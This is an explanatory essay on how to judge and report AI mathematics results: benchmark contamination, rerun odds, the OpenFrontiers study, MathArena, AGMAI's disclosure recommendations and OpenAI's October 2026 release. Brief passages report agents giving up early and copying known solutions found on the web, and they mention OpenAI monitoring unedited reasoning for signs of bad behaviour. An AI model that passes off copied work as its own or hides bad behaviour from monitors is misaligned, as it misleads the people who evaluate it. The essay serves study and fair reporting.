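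Access to the solutions doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, and a company could also benefit in subtler ways, such as by using the scores to choose between versions of a model. One way to check is to test the model on problems whose solutions the company lacks. In Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 problems in two runs, including five that were held back. That is 25% of the held-back problems and 11% of the ones OpenAI had. If access had helped much, GPT-5 Pro should have solved a larger share of the problems OpenAI had, but eight solved problems are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

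OpenAI's ownership of the problems also limits who can repeat a FrontierMath score. Epoch AI can test any model and publish the results, but it can't share the 300 problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. A university that doubts a score has to trust Epoch AI or test the model on only the 12 public problems. But the secrecy keeps the solutions out of training data.

Scores have since risen far above the disputed ones. In late 2025 Epoch AI measured 38% for a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the three easier tiers and 19% on Tier 4. OpenAI now reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4. Epoch AI still describes OpenAI as having exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark, so readers should ask who ran OpenAI's reported test and whether it included the problems OpenAI cannot see.

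### Why a rerun can fail

The simplest obstacle to repeating a result is that the model is unreleased. Internal OpenAI models produced the unit distance, Navier–Stokes and October 2026 results, and outsiders cannot use those models. A later public release helps only if it is the same model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after an internal version had produced the ten August results, but the history of o3 is a good reason not to assume the two versions are identical. Developers also withdraw old models, after which outsiders cannot rerun a result even with the complete prompt.

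A correctly reported result can fail to repeat by chance. If GPT-6 Astra's true success rate on Erdős Problem 548 is one in three, as its few attempts suggest, three reruns would all fail about 30% of the time. Ten reruns would all fail less than 2% of the time, so ten straight failures would be good evidence that the true rate is lower.

Rarer successes take an outsider many more attempts to reproduce. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, ten reruns will all fail 82% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success takes about 150 attempts, which would cost $45,000 at $300 each. A handful of failed reruns is therefore weak evidence against a claim that a model solved a problem once, though it can refute a claim that the model solves the problem reliably.

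Technical faults can also lower a score. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch's rules generally counted these as failures. The model solved one problem, for a score of 2%. It would have scored 19% if it had also solved all eight affected problems, though that is very unlikely. Unless a report gives the number of such errors, readers can't tell whether any occurred.

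Developers often treat the harness as a trade secret, which makes results hard to repeat. *QED* (2026) criticizes most high-profile demonstrations for relying on closed systems, unreleased models or workflows that people direct. Its developers released their own proof-writing system, including the proof checker, as open-source software. With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, the checker accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, or 8%. Outsiders can rerun the system to see whether they get a similar rate, as long as GPT-5.5 remains available.

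### Public models on problems solved in 2026

Once a solution is public, a model may find it instead of working it out. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, tested this by giving public models 40 research problems that people or AI systems had solved in 2026. AI systems supplied the key mathematics for 27 of the solutions, including 21 from OpenAI models. Yao and colleagues don't separate the problems first solved by unreleased models, but their study is the closest thing to a large rerun of such results.

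They ran seven models in the software that developers provide for coding agents. Each attempt had up to three hours, and only a proof in Lean counted. The models tried every problem first without a search tool, then with search limited to material from before 6 January 2026, a week before the earliest solution, and then with the live web. Commands on the test machine had no network access in any setting. A separate program ran and logged the permitted searches.

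Many agents gave up within minutes, so Yao and colleagues ran each test two ways. In one, an attempt ended when the agent stopped. In the other, the software kept sending the agent back to work until it stalled, ran out of time or submitted a proof that passed a preliminary check.

| Model | No search, agent may stop | No search, agent sent back to work | Live web, agent sent back to work |
|---|---|---|---|
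| GPT-6.1-sol | 2 | 7 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| GPT-6-luna | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The best model solved 18% of the problems without search and 68% with the live web. Most of that improvement came from copying or adapting known solutions. Across all live-web runs, 167 of the 181 successes came after the agent had opened a page containing a solution. For example, a DeepMind agent had already solved Erdős Problem 152, and its Lean proof had been public since April. The public models failed in all 28 attempts at the problem without the live web but succeeded in 11 of 14 with it, each time after opening the problem's page or a discussion that linked to the proof.

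The problems that AI had solved were especially hard for the public models. Across both ways of running the agents, and with either no search or the restricted one, the models solved a problem 53 times. Three problems that people had solved with short constructions account for 44 of those successes. That leaves at most nine successes in the 756 attempts at the 27 problems that AI had solved:

9 ÷ 756 = 1.2%

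This low rate shows that someone who spends an afternoon with one of these public models should not expect to reproduce the year's AI discoveries. It doesn't show that the original results were false or that developers exaggerated them. GPT-6 Astra was not among the seven models, and a three-hour limit would have stopped it before both of its official successes on FrontierMath Erdős, which took 15 and 16 hours. The original systems may also have written their proofs in ordinary prose first.

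A rerun can also fail because the software lets the agents stop too early. GPT-6.1-sol went from two solutions to seven when the only change was how persistently the software kept its agents working, so a tester who let them stop on their own would have missed most of what the model could do.

### Keeping known solutions out

A training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered a model's training data, is the usual defence against contamination. Yao and colleagues argue that it isn't enough when an earlier model from the same developer found the solution, because the developer may have trained the newer model on the proof before publishing it. They therefore also report scores that exclude both problems solved on or before the cutoff and problems solved by the developer's own models.

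These exclusions leave only 15 of the 40 problems for an OpenAI model with a cutoff at the end of June 2026, and five for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose cutoff Yao and colleagues put in September. GPT-6.1-sol solved four of its 15 remaining problems and three of the 25 excluded ones, so there is no sign that it benefited from solutions in its training data. But the excluded problems may have been harder, which could hide such a benefit.

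Turning off internet access stops a model from looking up a solution online, but the files it receives may still contain the answer. At least 35 problem files in the Formal Conjectures library recorded the answer to a solved problem in the benchmark, so Yao and colleagues kept the library's problem files out of the test environment. They also removed comments that hinted at answers and gave each problem a meaningless label. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI similarly gives models an offline collection of mathematics papers and a computer algebra system instead of internet access.

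Neither defence is needed if the problems are newer than the model. MathArena, a project by Balunovic and colleagues, tests models on contests such as the AIME as soon as the organisers release the questions. Each model attempts each question four times, using the settings its developer recommends and no further tuning. Software compares numerical answers with the official ones, a second model checks the comparison, and people look at any disagreement. Two judges grade each proof independently, without knowing which model wrote it.

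The team publishes its code and all the models' answers, so others can rerun the tests and check the grading. By the autumn of 2025 it had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, for about $2,000 in fees to model providers. Outside testing like this therefore costs little compared with a single attempt to find out what happened in a large private run.

Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 AIME, which OpenAI had used to present o1 and o3-mini. A model's high score on an old contest is therefore poor evidence of how it will score on the next one.

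Contest questions don't stay fresh for long, because developers of later models could have trained on them. MathArena therefore adds a warning to a result if the model came out after the contest. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after all four contests with numerical answers, so its 91.3% average has the warning. This rule may be too strict, since a model's training data can end months before its release, but outsiders usually can't verify when it ended.

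Glazer suggested a similar schedule of collecting 30 new, harder problems each month, testing all the models immediately and then publishing everything. This would let outsiders inspect the questions without giving developers time to train on them. However, mathematicians would have to keep writing good problems. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, written by someone who has helped select contest problems, describes creative problems with numerical answers as surprisingly hard to make.

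Epoch AI publishes as much of its work as its problems allow. For FrontierMath, it publishes the prompt, the code, a log of changes and full transcripts for public questions. For FrontierMath Erdős, it can also publish the problems, so anyone with about $20,000 can repeat a complete run of 68 attempts if the model is still available.

Outsiders who want to test an unreleased model need the developer's cooperation. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) presents a set of open problems that its creators expected public models to fail to solve. In July 2026 they began working with OpenAI to try the company's internal models and harness on the problems. The results include a proof of a symmetry that had lacked a direct combinatorial explanation and counterexamples to three conjectures. Because outsiders chose the problems, OpenAI could not pick only those it expected to solve. The proposed solution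 to one problem appeared in OpenAI's October release, so any later test of a public model on that problem will have to ensure that the model has no access to the solution.

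## Reporting a result so that others can judge it

A developer already has nearly all the information an outsider needs to judge its solve rate, including the prompts, logs and bills. In September 2026, nine mathematicians published recommendations on how much of it an AI company should release with its results.

### The Advisory Group's recommendations

The nine make up the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to AGMAI, OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, and with OpenAI's agreement they set up an independent group instead. They are unpaid, and Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from the usual confidentiality. Although OpenAI had a part in the group's origin, the recommendations do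 not read like what an AI company would ask for. The group's first recommendation is that AI labs stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that nobody else can use.

On 21 September, OpenAI's Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence announced that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The group used a form on its website to ask mathematicians how OpenAI should release the results, and received over 600 replies. It published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026) eight days after the announcement.

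The group says that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the recommendations. A plurality is the largest group and can be less than half. The form was open to anyone, so the replies came from people who cared enough to write. They are better evidence of what concerned mathematicians wanted than of what the whole profession thinks.

For each result, the group wants the lab to publish the model's name, the prompts, a chain of thought (which may be a summary), the time taken and the estimated cost. The lab should also explain how it came to use AI on that problem. If it releases many results at once, it should also publish how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve. The lab should write proofs in Lean or a similar language as far as possible, and clearly note what remains unformalised.

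Under these rules, OpenAI would have reported how many problems it attempted alongside its ten advances of August 2026. But a lab could follow the rules fully and readers might still be unable to work out pass@1, because the rules don't mention the number of attempts per problem. The lab would also be asked to report the cost of each released result, but that need not include the money spent on failures.

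The phrase "comparable difficulty" also leaves room for judgement. Suppose a lab attempts 4,000 problems, solves 372 and decides that 2,000 of the failures were much harder than anything it solved. It would report 1,628 comparable failures, and its solve rate would appear as 372 ÷ 2,000 = 19% instead of 9%. Asking labs for the total number of problems attempted, along with any comments on their difficulty, would prevent this.

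The detailed rules apply only to results that the people who prompted the AI do not understand. If a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI recommends the traditional route of a preprint, a journal and talks. That route has never required anyone to count failures. A company whose staff fully understood a proof could therefore keep its prompts, costs and failed attempts private without violating the recommendations.

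### What the October release met

OpenAI released its 372 results a week later and said it had drawn on the group's advice. The table compares the release with the recommendations.

| Recommended item | What OpenAI released | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Model's name | "Internal frontier model" | No |
| Prompts | Those for ten results | In part |
| Chain of thought, at least in summary | Summaries for the same ten | In part |
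| Time taken | No figure in the announcement | Apparently not |
| Estimated cost | Average compute per result, in hours of ChatGPT Pro | In part |
| How the problems were chosen | No explanation in the announcement | Apparently not |
| Comparable problems tried without success | About 3,600 failures of unstated difficulty | Mostly |
| Formal proofs | Lean proofs for some results, with more to follow | In part |
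| A repository that no AI lab controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub | No |

The number of failures is the most valuable item, because outsiders have no other way to get it. OpenAI could have named the model with almost no effort. It is probably the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, since OpenAI links the words "internal frontier model" to that announcement. The model began training on 28 August and had solved more than 100 problems by 21 September, so the results may come from several versions of it. If so, a name alone would not identify the version behind each result, but a date or version number would.

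The share of Lean proofs shows how easily a percentage can be reported without a clear denominator. Leech and colleagues give the share as 42% in a summary of the 372 results, which would make about 156 results with a complete Lean proof. But Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises an article in The Verge, traces the 42% to 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts. The number of the 372 results with a Lean proof could therefore be well above 156, and as high as 300, which would be 7.5% of the 4,000 attempted problems rather than 3.9%.

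OpenAI did the opposite of what the group first requested. It said that continuing to evaluate internal models on mathematics was important for developing tools for scientists, and that it was working to release this model responsibly. It was more accommodating about where to host results, saying it was still looking at repositories run by the mathematical community.

### What mathematicians disclose about their own work

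Mathematicians who want more openness from AI companies are not very consistent about disclosing their own use of AI. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* lists disclosure of AI use among the main rules of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and historians had drawn up by June 2026. Three months later, most new papers in two fields still had no statement about AI.

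That count comes from *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026). De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, opened every new paper in classical analysis and representation theory that appeared from 14 to 18 September on arXiv, the website where mathematicians post papers before peer review.

| Statement about AI | Classical analysis | Representation theory | Both | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
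| None | 42 | 43 | 85 | 55.9% |
| No AI used | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.9% |
| Used only for language, typesetting or figures | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.3% |
| Used for the mathematics | 28 | 25 | 53 | 34.9% |
| All papers | 76 | 76 | 152 | 100% |

About a third of the papers reported using AI for the mathematics, and De Bie thinks the real share is probably higher. It would be 35% if none of the 85 papers without a statement on AI use had used it this way, and 91% if all of them had. Among papers with a statement, 79% reported mathematical use, but readers can't use that figure to narrow the range because authors who used AI have more reason to write a statement.

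De Bie also emailed all the papers' authors, about 300 people, and asked them to disclose their use of AI or state that they had used none. He had received 33 replies, a few of them written by AI, when he wrote up the results. Several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their papers. Some refused to name the exact model they had used, and one of them referred him to a long footnote in another paper.

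He recommends that authors name the models and say which sections, theorems or lemmas they helped with, and whether they explored ideas, proved results or reviewed drafts. He also recommends that authors disclose money or early access from AI companies. This would let readers judge how much of a paper is the authors' own work, but it wouldn't help them estimate a solve rate, because an author could follow all of the advice without mentioning that the model had failed on 49 other problems.

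Rules requiring AI statements are only beginning to appear. According to De Bie, Springer has told the editors of one of its journals that it will require them for all new submissions by the end of 2026. arXiv evidently wasn't enforcing such a requirement in September, since the 85 papers had no statement, but one of its editors promised De Bie to look into it.

A weak disclosure rule may not achieve much. SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, required authors to disclose their use of AI. Kretschmer (2026), who served on its programme committee, writes in *On AI Disclosures* that the rule was so vague that it was effectively useless. He reports that authors who broke it rarely faced a penalty, and that few who followed it gave enough detail to help the reviewers.

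SODA received about 50% more submissions than expected. Kretschmer reviewed 42 papers and judged at least 12 of them, or 29%, to be poor papers that relied heavily on AI. About a third of all submissions were beyond the expected number, so his 29% is consistent with his suggestion that such papers account for the increase, though one reviewer's papers are a small sample. Six of the 12 were obviously bad, but the others were harder to detect. One of these got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and missed that the later proofs had no substance.

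In another case, the authors admitted they had never read their own submission. A language model had written it, and they wanted to see if it would get past human referees. They also planned to use the referees' comments to train the model. If they announce only the accepted papers, the experiment will also produce reporting bias.

Kretschmer therefore wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure, and researchers to treat it as part of the research. A precise rule would give a committee clear grounds for rejecting a paper from someone who hadn't read it, even if that person was also dishonest on the disclosure form. SODA's rule seldom gave such grounds. Kretschmer concedes that disclosure won't solve every problem.

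### Reasons for withholding details

OpenAI didn't explain in its October announcement why it included only ten prompts and ten summaries. It had cited competitive advantage as one reason for keeping a model's reasoning private when it presented o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* in September 2024. A full trace shows rivals how a model approaches a problem, and they could use it to train their own models.

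Another reason was safety monitoring. OpenAI wanted to check the model's unedited reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, so it did not want to train the model to make that reasoning presentable. That reasoning may therefore contain things a company would rather not show users.

These are serious reasons for withholding full traces, and AGMAI in effect accepts them by allowing a summary. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the number of attempts or the total cost, because neither would help a rival build a model. Disclosing many failures might embarrass a company, but AGMAI asks labs not to treat mathematical results as marketing.

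Disclosure also takes work. AGMAI accepts this as a reason for releasing a proof before it is in Lean, if formalising it would cause "unacceptable delays". It is less willing to excuse poor citations and unclear writing. Its members argue that language models now make both much easier to improve, so the lab should do this work instead of leaving it to mathematicians. Kretschmer also rejects the idea that disclosure is just another chore. In the two-sentence disclosure that opens his essay, he says that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find facts and legal precedents, recall words and help with the bibliography, and that he did all the writing.

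The remaining reason is security. In September OpenAI said that discoveries in mathematics could have a wide range of applications, and that this made responsible deployment important beyond mathematics. This is a reason to be careful about releasing a powerful model, and sometimes a proof. If a model found a way to break a widely used cipher, its developer should warn the people who depend on the cipher before publishing the method. But the developer could still say how many problems the model had attempted and how much the attempts had cost. For most of pure mathematics, it is hard to see how publishing a prompt could be dangerous.

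### Whether solved problems are the right thing to count

Some mathematicians object to the score itself, however well a company reports it. On 11 September 2026, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, the real goal of mathematics. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers could damage this process. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

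Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that these objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before, for example with computer-assisted proofs. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects that many mathematicians will have to work together to interpret AI proofs, as they already do with some human ones.

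FrontierMath Erdős gives a small example of that work. GPT-6 Astra disproved Problem 1 by constructing a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points) and found this more natural. Adamczewski and Bloom describe their explanations of the model's proofs as placeholders until experts have written proper papers. The solve rate doesn't depend on any of this work.

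Their benchmark also doesn't test whether a model can find good questions. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. The medallists are therefore right to warn about what a solve rate measures. A company that wants to claim progress in mathematics, rather than in solving mathematical problems, needs other evidence, such as new methods that mathematicians have taken up. But someone trying to settle a particular conjecture will still want to know the solve rate.

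### A reporting form

The one-page form below lists what a reader needs to know to judge a solve rate. The middle column describes GPT-6 Astra's official run on FrontierMath Erdős. The right-hand column describes OpenAI's October release, using figures from OpenAI, Leech and colleagues, The Express Tribune, Dent and Signal Desk. "Blank" means none of these five sources gives the information, although some of it may be in the release's repository.

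| Item | FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's October 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted set | 68 conjectures from 65 open problems | About 4,000 research problems |
| Selection rule | Bloom's choice of the hardest and most interesting of 652, made in advance | Blank |
| Attempts per problem | One | Blank |
| Stopping rule | A verified proof, $300 or 72 hours | Blank |
| Budget and total spending | $300 per attempt; about $20,000 in total with that limit, or $36,000 to $38,000 as run | Three hours of ChatGPT Pro compute for an average result; total blank |
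| Prompt | Fixed in advance, with no hints from people | Published for ten results |
| Harness | Published; Lean, Python, algebra software and 476,000 offline papers | One agent for most results; tools blank |
| Human interventions | None | One prompt for most results; the rest blank |
| Verifier | Comparator, for Lean proofs | Lean for 300 of 719 manuscripts; the rest blank |
| Failures | 66 of 68 | About 3,600; list of problems blank |
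| Trace | Summaries of the proofs in the paper, no full traces | Summaries for ten results |
| Model version | Pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra | Blank |

Before the first attempt, the person running the test should fill in and date the lines on the attempted set, the selection rule, the number of attempts, the stopping rule, the budget and the verifier, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. The other lines can only be filled in after the run.

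The form also needs space for reporting errors and technical faults. FrontierMath Erdős has two spending totals because its meter used the wrong prices, and a reader who saw only the lower total would underestimate the run's cost. Adamczewski and Bloom also left out any of their additional attempts that technical faults ended before a verdict. That is reasonable if the faults were unrelated to the model's performance, but a developer should report how many such attempts it excluded. Otherwise, it could label some ordinary failures as technical faults and remove them from the denominator.

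Filling in two of the October blanks would help readers considerably. They could use the number of attempts per problem to put limits on pass@1, and the total compute to work out how much compute each result took, including failures. OpenAI should be able to get both numbers from its logs without publishing any of the model's reasoning.
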